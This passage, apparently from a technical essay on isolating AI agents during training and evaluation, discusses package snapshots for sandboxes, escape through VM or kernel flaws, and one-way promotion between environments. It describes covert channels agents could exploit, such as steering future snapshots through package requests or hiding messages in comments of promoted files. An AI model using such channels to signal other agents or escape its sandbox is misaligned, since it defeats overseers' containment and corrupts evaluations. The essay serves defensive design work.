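200 × 50 GB + 32,000 × 0.5 GB = 26,000 GB,

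or 26 terabytes. When a run ends, the operator deletes its changes.

Putting packages into the images can take a lot of storage. Adding 2 gigabytes to each of the 11,266 base images that DeepSeek used in one week would take about 22.5 terabytes, unless many images shared stored layers. The method suits a small benchmark with known requirements better than a platform whose tasks change every day.

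The snapshot's realism depends on how complete it is. If an agent requests five packages and the snapshot has a 98% chance of containing each one, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

Raising coverage to 99.9% per package reduces this to 0.5%. An evaluator can use each project's dependency files and trial runs with a private mirror to estimate which packages agents need. The evaluator should also count missing packages during the real runs, because these gaps could make a capable model look weak.

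Old packages pose less danger in a sealed sandbox than on an ordinary computer. An agent can already run any code inside the sandbox, so a flaw in an old spreadsheet library gives it little extra power. Flaws in the virtual machine software or the host's kernel matter much more, because they can let the agent escape. The operator should therefore update the host quickly, even when a benchmark requires a package mirror frozen at the task's date.

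If a benchmark's tests already pass offline, removing package access is the simplest choice and leaves the least to check. A private snapshot is better when the task includes choosing and installing packages. A shared live mirror is hard to justify for capable agents in training or evaluation, because its main advantages are convenience and current packages, and the operator can get most of both by refreshing snapshots often.

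Agents in production more often need current packages, including security fixes released that day. A mirror can serve these packages, and a company can still give each customer a separate cache and block training and evaluation agents from accessing any of the caches.

### One-way promotion between environments

A company can build the snapshots with an intake service that downloads packages, checks them and assembles approved sets for training, evaluation and production. Each environment then receives its own copy under its own credentials. Suppose tabfix 1.5 fixes a security flaw but also contains the answer to `sheet-task`. The intake service can send it to production that day and to training in the next weekly snapshot, while the evaluation of `sheet-task` keeps version 1.4.2.

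The intake service should send these copies on a schedule and accept no requests from the sandboxes, because a request for a package would itself carry information out of the run. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* similarly treats a request from one program to another as a form of modification, because receiving it changes the second program's state.

Automatically adding packages to the snapshot can reopen the channel. Suppose the operator logs every package that agents request but the snapshot lacks, then adds them all to next week's snapshot. An agent can then influence what later agents see by choosing what to request. With 1,000 possible additions, this channel can carry up to 1,000 bits from one week's runs to the next, even though every snapshot is read-only. The operator can avoid this by choosing additions from the projects' own dependency files, or by having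 a person approve a short list based on what the tasks require.

Some useful material has to move from a run back to a shared environment. DeepSeek, for example, has agents build environments in which other agents later train. In Sandhu's arrangement, this means moving a file from *A*ᵢ or *H* down to *L*, which the ordinary rules forbid. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, allowed trusted programs to break the corresponding rule, but only after someone had shown that the programs wouldn't cause the leaks the rule was meant to prevent.

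A promotion service could fill this role by accepting only the source files that a new task needs, rebuilding the image in a clean environment and discarding everything else the agent left behind. This prevents agents from passing messages through leftover caches and hidden directories, but the accepted files can still contain a message in a comment or a variable name. The service can reduce that risk by removing comments and limiting file sizes, and a reviewer can inspect what remains before other agents receive it.
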